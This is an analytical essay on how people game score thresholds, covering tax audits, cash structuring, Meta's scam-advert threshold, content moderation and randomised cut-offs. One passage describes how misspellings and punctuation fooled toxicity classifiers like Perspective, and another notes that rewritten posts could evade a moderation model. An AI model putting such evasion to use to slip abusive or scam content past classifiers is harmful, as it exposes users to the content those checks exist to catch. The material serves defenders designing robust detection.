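US companies could lower their chance of a tax audit by staying just below $10 million in assets. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, used Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tax returns and audit records from 2000 to 2010 to study mainly C corporations, which pay tax on their own profits. In 2002 and 2003, companies just above $10 million were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below. The gap grew to 13.7 points in 2004 and 2005, and IRS staff could not tell the researchers why.

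In 2002 and 2003, the number of companies at each level of reported assets changed smoothly across the $10 million threshold. In 2004 and 2005, more companies than expected reported assets just below the threshold, and fewer than expected reported assets just above it. Companies near the threshold had lowered their reported assets by about $0.5 million, or 5%.

A company's motive for staying below a threshold is easier to identify when the threshold is based on assets rather than income. Under-reporting income lowers a company's tax bill, whether or not the company is thinking about audits. Under-reporting assets doesn't directly save any tax, so a company that does it to stay below a threshold is probably responding to something else that changes at the threshold.

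Two things besides the audit rate also changed at $10 million. From 2002, an IRS division for larger businesses handled companies above the line, but that alone didn't lead to bunching. From 2004, C corporations above the line also had to file Schedule M-3, a detailed form that explains how the profits in their accounts differ from their taxable income. The audit gap widened in the same year, so bunching in 2004 and 2005 could have been a response to either the form or the wider gap.

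To test whether companies were avoiding audits or the form, DeBacker and colleagues looked at S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on their profits. S corporations above $10 million had to file the form from 2006, but their audit rates stayed below 5% and did not jump at the threshold. They showed no clear bunching in 2006 and 2007. C corporations still had to file the form in 2009 and 2010, but they stopped bunching when the difference in audit rates across the threshold shrank to about 4 percentage points. Both results suggest that companies were avoiding audits rather than the form.

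Two details don't fit so well. S corporations bunched in 2008 and 2009, although their audit gap was only 1.4 points. And C corporations didn't respond to the 7.5-point gap in 2002 and 2003. They may have needed time to notice it, since the IRS publishes audit rates by company size each year.

Companies that avoid an audit aren't necessarily cheating on their taxes. DeBacker and colleagues found no sign that companies just below the line paid unusually little tax on their income. They estimate that an audit costs a company of this size about $6,700 in staff time and leads to an average of $50,000 in extra tax. If crossing the line raises the chance of an audit by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is 10% of $56,700, or $5,670. Many companies may not have misreported their assets either. Hiding assets should have made their profits look high compared with the assets they reported, but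 their profits didn't look high, so the companies probably did hold fewer assets.

### Cash deposits under the reporting limit

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Financial institutions filed 20.5 million of these reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

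Some people split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid a report, which is a crime called structuring. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of a customer depositing $9,900 on several different days. FinCEN also describes a man who told a bank teller filling in a report on him that he thought banks reported only amounts over $10,000. The teller replied that they reported amounts of $10,000 and above. He then began keeping his deposits below $10,000. Banks noticed cash deposits of $9,000 to $9,900, totaling more than $540,000, and reported them as suspicious. A jury convicted him on nearly 60 charges.

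Staying below one threshold had exposed him to a second check that looked at the pattern of deposits. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper on money laundering, explains that screening software can easily detect structuring from the size and frequency of deposits across branches. The retailer could use a similar check to catch customers who split one large claim into several small ones. However, criminals can avoid structuring by mixing their cash with the takings of a restaurant or concert venue, so that the deposits look like ordinary income and don't need to stay below $10,000.

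### Measuring the excess

To measure bunching, DeBacker and colleagues compare the observed distribution with the one they would expect if the threshold didn't exist. They sort companies with assets of $7 million to $13 million into bins $50,000 wide and count the companies in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the threshold so that the bunching doesn't affect the curve. The expected count in bin j is:

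expected countⱼ = β₀ + β₁aⱼ + β₂aⱼ² + β₃aⱼ³ + β₄aⱼ⁴

Here aⱼ is the midpoint of the bin, and the β values are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The next step is to add up the differences on each side of the threshold:

excess = Σ (observed count − expected count), on the favourable side

missing = Σ (expected count − observed count), on the unfavourable side

Each company that shrinks to get below $10 million adds one to the excess below the line and one to the shortfall above it, so the excess and the shortfall should be equal. The researchers widen the excluded region until the two match. To estimate how much of the excess could be due to chance, they repeat the calculation on many artificial datasets, made by randomly reusing the differences between the curve and the real counts.

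The same method works for the retailer, except that the favourable side is above the threshold. Suppose each bin in this part of the scale normally has twice as many claims as the one before it.

| Approval score | Expected claims | Claims in the week of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86–0.88 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.88–0.90 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.90–0.92 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.92–0.94 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
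| 0.94–0.96 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

Even without last month's records, the retailer could estimate the expected 4,000 from the other bins, since it is twice the count in the bin below and half the count in the bin above. The excess is 400 claims, or 10%. Comparing only the bins on either side of the threshold would mislead, because the upper one holds twice as many claims even in an ordinary week.

The retailer can't use the step that makes the two totals equal, because the attacker added 400 claims instead of altering ones that would have arrived anyway, which leaves no gap below the threshold.

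If claims arrive independently, a weekly count of about 4,000 typically varies by its square root, about 63. An excess of 400 is more than six times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But sales and holidays also make weekly counts vary. If the band's count normally varies by about 200, an excess of 400 or more would occur by chance about once a year.

A density test looks for a jump exactly at the threshold. It estimates the height of the distribution there twice, once from the items above and once from those below:

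jump = ln(height estimated from above) − ln(height estimated from below)

Without gaming, the jump should be close to zero. If the shaped claims were spread through the band like ordinary ones, the height from above would be 10% too high and the jump would be about 0.1. If the shaped claims all scored below 0.902, they would be much easier to see, because the narrow slice between the threshold and 0.902 would hold about 690 claims instead of the usual 290 or so.

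Berg and colleagues applied Justin McCrary's density test to the first ratings that officers obtained and found no jump at either cut-off. This fits their explanation that officers manipulated the later attempts. But the test's standard error was 0.25 when the cut-off was 14 and 0.11 when it was 11, so it couldn't have reliably detected a jump of 0.1, like the retailer's.

### Finding scores that nobody had a reason to change

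Fitting a curve works only if the items outside the excluded region are free of gaming, so separate data can provide a safer comparison. Colombia's poverty score ran from 0 to 100, and urban families needed 47 or less to qualify for most benefits. To check whether the jump in official scores at 47 reflected actual poverty, Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from national household surveys, in which nobody gained by looking poor. The survey scores showed no jump at 47, so a change in the economy was an unlikely cause.

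They also recalculated the official scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so people had mainly manipulated the answers rather than the final scores. A retailer that only checked whether its model had scored each claim correctly would miss this kind of gaming.

The retailer has no household survey, but it could score the first version of each claim, before the customer replaced a photograph or changed the reason for the refund. It could also move its threshold to 0.91 for a few weeks. If the excess moved too, as the extra attempts did at the European bank, that would almost certainly mean people were responding to the threshold.

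### When bunching misleads

People may have lawful reasons to stay on one side of a threshold. In *The Cost of Consumer Collateral*, Collier, Ellis and Keys (2023) studied a US disaster-loan programme that required households to offer their home as security if they borrowed more than a certain amount. Borrowers bunched below the threshold because they didn't want to risk their homes, and the paper estimates that the median borrower would give up 40% of the loan to avoid doing so. In his mortgage study, Berg did not base his main estimate on the cut-off at 100% of a home's value, partly because people who borrow exactly 100% are probably different from those who borrow more.

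Reported figures also bunch at round numbers, and people may round a figure without meaning to deceive. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below one. The evidence of misreporting was that those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where the average rate was 20%. The difference was more than 40 points when nobody had verified the assets. Adding this pattern to a risk model helped it find bad loans, but the model also misclassified some safe ones.

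The retailer would have the same problem if it treated all 4,400 claims in the band as suspect, because the excess doesn't show which of them are shaped.

Bunching can also be absent when manipulation is extensive. In one Colombian municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day and gave them all a score of 31, far below the limit of 47. A test of only the scores near the limit would have missed them. Camacho and Conover found them by searching for families with almost identical answers. They identified about 415,000 people nationwide this way, 97% of whom scored below 47, compared with only half of the people in the national survey.

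An attacker who can overshoot the retailer's threshold could hide in the same way. If the range from 0.96 to 0.98 normally holds 32,000 claims, another 400 would raise the count by only 1.25%. Overshooting takes more effort, but it could be worthwhile if the retailer checks only the threshold band. Like the officials in Colombia, the attacker might still leave other traces, such as the same photograph in many claims.

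Attackers who can't control the score precisely also produce less bunching. Suppose a fraudster files 800 bad claims whose scores are spread evenly between 0.84 and 0.96. Half of them pass, so the retailer approves 400 bad claims, as before. But only about 133 fall in the threshold band, an excess of about 3% that would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy week. The 400 that don't pass go to the review queue, where staff may notice what they have in common.

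## Thresholds in advertising and content moderation

Social networks remove adverts and posts whose risk score is above a threshold, and usually leave the rest up unless somebody reports them. An adversary therefore tries to make adverts and posts that score below the threshold.

The best-documented case is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta's automated systems estimated the chance that each advertiser was committing fraud. The company banned advertisers only if the estimate was at least 95%, and it charged suspects below that threshold more for their adverts.

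### What a 95% threshold implies

If Meta's scores were calibrated, 940 of every 1,000 advertisers scored at 94% would be fraudsters, and all 1,000 could go on advertising. Such a high threshold makes sense only if banning an honest business is much worse than missing a fraudster. Suppose a wrongful ban costs B, a missed fraudster costs L, and the probability of fraud is p. Banning is cheaper on average when

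p × L > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + L)

This gives a threshold of 95% when B is 19 times L. A company that thought the two mistakes equally bad would ban at 50%. The documents don't show that Meta chose its threshold this way, but under this formula the threshold depends on whose losses are counted. Meta loses a customer when it wrongly bans an advertiser, while most of the loss from a missed scam falls on the people who believe the advert.

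Reuters reported, citing a February 2025 document, that Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest adverts also counted towards the limit. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

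Meta was also lenient with repeat offenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. If Meta flagged one in ten of a scammer's adverts (an invented rate), the scammer could run about 80 before the eighth flag.

Meta disputes the scale of the problem. In late 2024 it projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. Stone said the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give a corrected figure. A Meta manager later said that real scams "might" have accounted for 3–4%, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That would be $5 billion to $7 billion. Stone also said that user reports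 of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

### The letter and the spirit of the policy

Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The other 77%, about 112, broke the spirit of the rules but not the letter. These scams included fake concert tickets, designer goods at 80% off, and job adverts from people posing as large technology companies.

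Lowering the threshold wouldn't reliably catch these adverts. If a company trains and checks its model against the written policy, adverts that comply with the policy count as acceptable, even when the model identifies their content with high confidence. The police chose the examples, so 77% is not an estimate for scam adverts in general. The figure also doesn't show why the adverts complied. Some scammers may have studied the rules, while others may have run ordinary scams that the rules happened not to cover.

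### Adapting to the line or drawing it leniently

Scams may get through on Meta's platforms because scammers change their behaviour to stay below the threshold, or because the company sets the threshold so high that they don't need to. The documents directly show that the threshold is lenient. They also show scammers adapting, but not specifically to stay below a score of 95%.

Most of the evidence of adaptation comes from China. In 2024, Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers, or more than $3 billion, came from adverts for scams and other banned content. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to investigate, described an industry of "ad optimization specialists" who exploited weaknesses in Meta's enforcement. Other firms sold tools that hid an advertiser's identity or made a fraudulent advert look harmless, and fake and stolen accounts were widespread.

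None of this shows that advertisers adjusted their adverts until they scored 94%. To show that, a researcher would need to find scores bunched just below 95%. Many scammers would have had no reason to adjust their adverts so precisely, because an advertiser who naturally scores 60% is already safe from a ban, just as a bad refund claim that naturally scores 0.93 needs no alteration.

Some scammers could get around the threshold without lowering their score. Meta gave special protection to adverts bought through its largest Chinese agencies. If its systems flagged one of these adverts, the advert kept running until a person reviewed it, which might take days or never happen. According to an internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a very large audience. An overloaded review queue helped these scammers, as it does with Pix transfers that settle when no analyst is free.

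Horwitz tested the system by buying protected accounts from resellers for $30 or less each. He told the resellers openly that he wanted to run banned adverts. His adverts, which asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return on their money, appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 users. When he had tried without a protected account, Meta's systems had quickly shut down the flagged adverts.

Cheap accounts also weaken a ban. If a replacement account costs $30, lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% would close more accounts but might not stop the people behind them. When Meta's staff proposed closing some of the worst Chinese accounts in May 2025, they predicted that the revenue would return through accounts that stayed open.

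Stricter enforcement by a special team still cut banned adverts from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Adaptation may explain part of the rise, but the earlier fall shows that Meta could have stopped many of these adverts. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

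### Charging suspects more

Advertisers on Meta compete for space in an automated auction. Under Meta's policy of "penalty bids", a likely scammer whose risk score was too low for a ban had to pay more to win. The penalty increased with the score instead of starting at a single cut-off.

In a simplified example with invented prices, 1,000 views normally cost $10, and the platform adds $1 for every 5 percentage points an advertiser's fraud score is above 50%. Three advertisers, one of them honest, have a score of 90%, so each pays $18.

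| Advertiser | Earnings per 1,000 views | Profit at $10 | Profit at $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shop | $14 | $4 | −$4 |
| Small scam | $16 | $6 | −$2 |
| Large scam | $40 | $30 | $22 |

The surcharge drives out both the small scam and the honest shop, but the large scam stays because fraud is still profitable. The surcharge would have to exceed $30 to drive out the large scam. The platform doesn't know how much a scammer earns, but it doesn't need to know this for a ban to work.

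A purely graded penalty gives scammers less reason to cluster just below one score than a single cut-off does. Lowering a score from 90% to 85% saves a scammer only $1 per 1,000 views, whereas getting just below a ban threshold can save the whole business. But under a graded penalty, scammers still gain a little by lowering their score anywhere above 50%, and a test for bunching would probably miss such gradual changes. Meta combined a graded price with a ban at 95%, so its advertisers had both incentives.

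The Consumer Federation of America, which sued Meta in April 2026, objects that Meta earns more from riskier advertisers, according to KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*. Meta does earn more from each risky advert that still runs, but its total income may fall. In the example, the platform's income from the three advertisers falls from $30 to $18 if each was buying 1,000 views and nobody else buys the empty space. Stone said that Meta's tests of penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. The articles give no figures for either change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

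Meta's handling of one large advertiser shows the policy's weakness. The company found that more than half of the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging Tengze more, and cut ties only later.

A platform could instead limit how many people see a suspect's adverts. That would reduce the harm even from very profitable scams, and the platform would earn less from a suspect instead of more.

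### Verification and regulation

Checking advertisers' identities makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned person can't simply open another account. When Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory, scam adverts there immediately fell by up to 29%, according to Meta's own tests. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked adverts more often in other countries, so some of the harm moved. Taiwan's government reports falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. Those figures cover particular kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also introduced other measures, including its own system for scanning adverts.

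In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses. Because the target is a share of revenue, the unverified 10% could include a large number of small advertisers. Scammers can also get around verification by renting a verified account or submitting forged documents, which Propellerfish found them making with AI. Meta didn't mention the 95% threshold or penalty bids in the announcement, and it is unclear whether the company still uses either.

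Platforms can also change what regulators' checks find. Japanese officials searched Meta's public advert library for scams. Meta's staff learned which words the officials used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams that appeared. Eventually the staff's searches found no scams for four days in a row. The deletions removed real scams, but they also made the search results a poor guide to adverts that used other words. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that fewer scam adverts in the library means fewer on the platform.

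Several lawsuits now challenge Meta's choices. The County of Santa Clara argues in its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) that penalty bids let scammers keep competing in the auction, which raises prices for honest advertisers. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants Meta to give up its profits from the adverts and the court to appoint a monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). These complaints draw heavily on the Reuters articles, so they add little independent evidence about the threshold.

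The outcome of the Consumer Federation's case against Meta over scam adverts may depend on Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Federation disputes Meta's claim to this protection. In June, a federal judge dismissed a separate case about fraudsters' adverts on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

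After its own investigation, the European Union preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not doing enough to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam adverts, often automatically. The Commission proposes advertiser verification, easier reporting and better training for human reviewers. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

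The maximum fine is 6% of annual turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. In an earlier internal document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while in another it estimated that the legally riskiest scam adverts brought in $3.5 billion every six months. A larger expected fine increases L in the formula for the ban threshold, which gives the company a reason to ban at a lower score.

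### Coded spelling and borderline posts

People who write posts have adapted to moderation more visibly than advertisers, because anyone can see a changed spelling. Chancellor and colleagues documented such spellings on Instagram in their 2016 study *#thyghgapp*. Instagram used a list of banned words, rather than a model's score, to restrict hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Users responded by inventing variant spellings, which became more elaborate over time.

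Early models that scored text for toxicity had a similar weakness. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tested Perspective, a Google tool that rates how abusive a comment is. Misspelling an abusive word or adding punctuation could lower the score to that of a harmless comment while leaving the insult readable. A year later, Gröndahl and colleagues found that changes to spacing and added friendly words misled several hate-speech detectors. Current language models can read most such misspellings, but they have other weaknesses.

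A coded spelling that moderators can't recognise may also confuse the intended readers. Once enough people have learned it, moderators can learn it too.

Writers may also drift towards the policy line without trying to evade anything. In a 2018 essay, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line, people engage more with posts that are closer to it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike those posts. If so, a writer who repeats whatever gets the most reactions will end up near the line. This was the company's own claim, and the essay illustrated it with a sketched curve instead of data. Higher engagement near the line also doesn't show that writers know where the line is.

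Moving the line wouldn't solve this problem, because the posts just inside the new line would attract the most attention. Zuckerberg's answer was to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line, so that provocative posts would no longer spread further than milder ones. This is also a graded penalty, but the platform doesn't charge the writer money. The penalty still depends on a model that can tell how close a post is to breaking the rules, and it gives writers a reason to make a post look milder than it is.

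### What a confidence cut-off does for moderation

A platform can also let a model remove or leave up only the posts it is confident about, and send the rest to people. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this in October with Jev, the judge that writes no text, and a similar model called Laya. They measured how many decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8 and how many of those were right. In the tests shown here, both models also received similar posts with past moderation decisions.

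| Test | Model | Accuracy on all posts | Coverage at 0.8 or above | Accuracy at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts: safe or unsafe | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Bluesky posts: safe or unsafe | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| Tweets: offensive or not | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Reddit comments: which rule, if any | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Reddit comments: which rule, if any | Laya | 36.7% | 2.0% | 49.6% |
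| Facebook hate-speech policy: which rule, if any | Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |

On the Bluesky posts, the cut-off worked well for Jev. It would have handled about 2,650 of the 3,689 posts automatically, with about 150 mistakes. Jev was wrong on about 340 of the remaining 1,040 or so, which would go to people. Laya was slightly less accurate on posts where its confidence was high than on the whole set, so its confidence was useless for deciding which posts to automate.

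Jev did worse when it had to identify the exact rule a comment had broken. On Reddit comments, about one in five of its confident decisions was wrong. A platform that has to tell people which rule they broke would therefore need to review more posts or use a stricter cut-off.

Past decisions helped Jev apply written policies. With only the text of Facebook's hate-speech policy, it chose the right outcome for 29.4% of the test sentences. Adding five similar sentences with their decisions raised this to 51.6%. The examples seem to convey something about how people apply the policy that its wording leaves out, and Meta's rules lacked this too in the Singapore cases. But if the earlier decisions were inconsistent or biased, the model may repeat those faults.

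Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, leaving unsafe posts up and removing safe ones. Of the Bluesky posts, 1,105 were unsafe. If all of Jev's 150 or so confident mistakes were unsafe posts left up, about 14% of the unsafe posts would get through unread, compared with none if they were all safe posts removed. A platform choosing a threshold therefore needs to count these errors separately.

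Mazzoni and Failla used posts from existing collections that nobody had rewritten to get past Jev or Laya, so they didn't test an adaptive attacker. The forgeries that Li and colleagues tested on Jev suggest that such rewriting could work. Showing a model past decisions may also help attackers, who could imitate posts that moderators had already allowed.

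## Publishing, hiding or randomising the threshold

An organisation whose threshold people try to game can publish it, keep it secret, or draw it at random. Secrecy often fails because attackers learn the threshold from past decisions, and it can mislead honest people into aiming too low. A random draw looks more promising, because even an attacker who knows the whole rule can't predict which score will be enough.

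Economists have studied the same choice for tax audits since the 1980s. As with refund claims, the tax authority accepts most returns unread, and reporting a higher income makes a return look safer. Early work found random audits inferior, while later work on classifiers found that a random rule can outperform every fixed one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what is randomised and whether the organisation can keep its promises.

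### Random audits against a cut-off

In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) compared two ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. A random policy gives every return the same chance of an audit, while a cut-off policy audits people who report income below a threshold and accepts all other returns unchecked. They found that random audits are "weakly dominated", meaning that a cut-off does at least as well in every case and better in some.

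An example from *Who is audited?* (Kamijo, Uemura and Masuda, 2017), a later laboratory experiment, shows why. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and the tax rate is 20%. Anyone caught hiding income pays three times the tax on the hidden part. The authority can audit one return in four.

With random audits, hiding 100 of income avoids 20 in tax but leads to a payment of 60 a quarter of the time, or 15 on average. That is less than the tax avoided, so everybody who cares only about averages reports an income of zero. If the authority instead audits a third of the returns below 750 and none of the others, hiding 100 below the cut-off leads to an average payment of 20, so lying there gains nothing. People who earn more than 750 report exactly 750. The authority still audits a quarter of all returns, because three-quarters of them are below 750 and it audits a third of those.

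| Audit policy | Income reported | Average tax on reported income | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of all returns | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| A third of returns below 750 | True income, up to 750 | 93.75 | 0 | 93.75 |

If everyone reported honestly, the average would be 100. The cut-off gets closer to that because it avoids audits of high reported incomes, which are mostly wasted since nobody who earns 300 would falsely report 900. But with the cut-off, a quarter of taxpayers report exactly 750, and the authority never audits any of them.

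This result depends on several assumptions. Reinganum and Wilde show that a cut-off is the cheapest way to get truthful reports when taxes and fines are lump sums, which don't vary with income. *Tax Compliance*, a research review by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), adds that economists have shown the simple cut-off to be the best policy only under restrictive conditions. One is that taxpayers are risk-neutral, so they treat a sure loss of 20 and a one-in-three chance of losing 60 as equally bad.

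The authority must also be able to commit to its policy. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 article in the university's magazine, points out that under a cut-off the authority audits only people with no incentive to lie. The audits find nothing, but the authority has to keep doing them or people will start lying. A manager whose reviewers found no fraud for a year would be tempted to disband the team.

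Andreoni and colleagues consider an authority that decides whom to audit only after seeing the returns. In one equilibrium, every taxpayer hides the same amount, just enough for an audit to pay for itself. If an audit costs 60 and recovers 60 for every 100 hidden, everyone hides 100. The authority then breaks even on any audit, so it can choose some returns at random. Its audit rates never rise with reported income, but some lie between zero and one, whereas under a strict cut-off each return would be either certain to be audited or certain not to be.

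In a 1989 study that allowed for taxpayers who dislike risk, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found that in very general circumstances the tax authority should audit some returns at random and reward the people it finds to be honest. The reward makes honesty more attractive than lying, so the authority can deter lies without making an audit certain, and it saves money by doing fewer audits. Kim Border, a Caltech economist who had reached a similar conclusion about rewards with Joel Sobel, did not expect such rewards to become law. He doubted that it would be fair for a government to "throw the dice" and pay only some of its honest taxpayers.

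These findings conflict less than they seem to. Reinganum and Wilde reject audits that ignore what people report. Mookherjee and Png recommend audits that use the report but don't make the outcome certain. The cut-off in the example does this too, because it audits only a third of the returns below 750. US figures from around 1990, given by Andreoni and colleagues, also support using the available information. Audits selected by the tax authority brought in more than $5,500 each on average, compared with $289 for random ones. But these figures measure what audits recover, not how much evasion they prevent.

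Kamijo and colleagues tested the policies on 140 students who reported incomes for real money. People were significantly more honest when the authority audited whoever reported the lowest income in each group of four than when it used the cut-off at 750, although in theory that cut-off should have produced the most honest reports. One likely reason is that the cut-off at 750 left people with nothing to gain or lose by lying. An organisation that sets its deterrent at exactly this break-even point is relying on people to be honest when they are indifferent. A harsher cut-off, which audited half of the returns below 500, was about as effective as auditing the lowest report.

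### When random approval is more accurate

Without gaming, randomising decisions can't improve accuracy, because the organisation should always choose the likelier answer. Braverman and Garg show how gaming changes this. Suppose half of all applicants score 1 and are unqualified, while the other half score the maximum of 2 and are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5.

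If the institution accepts only applicants who score 2, the unqualified ones all move up to 2 and it accepts everybody, so its accuracy is 50%. Rejecting everybody also gives 50%. If it instead accepts everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1, moving up raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That gain of 0.5 only equals the cost of moving, so nobody moves. The institution then judges all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones correctly, which makes its accuracy 75%.

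Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the costs that qualified people bear to get accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a most efficient rule exists under which nobody has a reason to change their score. Any such rule has to satisfy this condition for every pair of scores x and x′:

chance of approval at x′ − chance of approval at x ≤ cost of moving from x to x′

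At the retailer, raising a claim's score by 0.01 costs an attacker $20, and a refund is worth $300. Disguising a claim is therefore unprofitable if the chance of approval rises by at most 20/300, or 6.7 percentage points, for each 0.01. One rule that meets this condition raises the chance steadily from zero at a score of 0.80 to 100% at 0.95 and above. However, the retailer now approves half of the undisguised bad claims that score 0.875.

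Such a rule is hard to keep. Once nobody changes their score, the institution in the example could accept only the applicants who score 2 and be right about all of them. This would work only once, because applicants who expected the switch would start changing their scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation to switch. The tax authority has the same problem when it must pay for audits that find nothing.

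Competition makes the promise even harder to keep. A single university has little influence on how students prepare, so it gains from choosing the applicants with the highest scores while the others keep randomising. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the information noisier, for example by restricting what institutions may see. It is easier to hold an institution to this than to a promise to ignore what it already knows. In some of their examples, the right amount of noise improves accuracy and also removes a disadvantage for a minority who find it harder or easier than the majority to change their scores.

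### Two rules and a coin

Braverman and Garg's results apply to a single score. Geary and Gouk allow any number of features and any type of classifier, and let the organisation choose a classifier at random for each decision. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, because the organisation can give one classifier a probability of 100%.

The random rule is strictly better if the best fixed classifier still makes some errors and two classifiers tie for best, with no single response by applicants that is a best response to both. The condition on the two classifiers could hold when they rely on different features, so that gaming one doesn't affect the other.

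The proof flips a coin between the two classifiers. Let R be the error rate of each when people respond to it in the best way. Whatever people do in response to the coin flip, it can be a best response to at most one of the two. The error rate is then R for that classifier and below R for the other, so:

average error rate = ½ × R + ½ × (something less than R) < R

If their response is not a best response to either classifier, both error rates are below R and the conclusion is the same.

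The argument assumes that a best response is the one that causes the organisation the most errors. That fits fraudsters, since every bad claim they get approved is an error, but not qualified loan applicants, whose successful responses prevent errors. If such applicants can satisfy only one of the two classifiers, the coin flip may lead to more wrongful rejections. The proof is more convincing for fraud than for the lending and admissions decisions that Geary and Gouk use as examples.

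Suppose the retailer has one model that checks photographs and another that checks order histories, and deceiving either costs $200. An attacker who knows which model the retailer will use makes $100 on a $300 claim. If the retailer flips a coin to choose the model, deceiving one brings in $150 on average and costs $200, while deceiving both brings in $300 and costs $400, so the attacker loses money either way. Requiring both models to approve would also deter the attacker, but every honest claim that failed either test would go to review. If deceiving each model cost only $100, the attacker would deceive both and make $100 despite the coin flip.

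### A threshold that moves

The same reasoning applies to a single model with a random threshold. Let c be the cost of raising a score by 0.01 and G the gain from approval. An attacker whose claim starts at 0.70 must spend 20c to reach a fixed threshold of 0.90, so the threshold deters the attacker if G is less than 20c.

Now suppose the retailer draws a separate threshold for each claim, with every value from 0.85 to 0.95 equally likely. The attacker knows the range but not the draw. The last two columns show the average profit for an attacker with a gain of 22c and for one with a gain of 30c.

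| Score after alteration | Chance of approval | Cost | Profit if G = 22c | Profit if G = 30c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (unchanged) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0% | 15c | −15c | −15c |
| 0.90 | 50% | 20c | −9c | −5c |
| 0.95 | 100% | 25c | −3c | 5c |

Within the range, each extra 0.01 costs c and raises the average gain by a tenth of G, so an attacker who has reached the range should continue to the top if G is above 10c. Reaching the top costs 25c in total, so the random threshold deters anyone for whom G is below 25c. The attacker who gains 22c would have made 2c with the fixed threshold but now does not alter the claim.

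Above 25c, the attacker overshoots to 0.95 and is certain to pass. A check after approval could still catch the claim. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti propose that organisations design their audits and scoring rule together.

A fixed threshold of 0.95 would deter the same attackers, but the random one sends fewer honest claims to review. If honest claims are evenly spread between 0.85 and 0.95, the random threshold approves half of them, the same share as a fixed threshold of 0.90. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would approve none.

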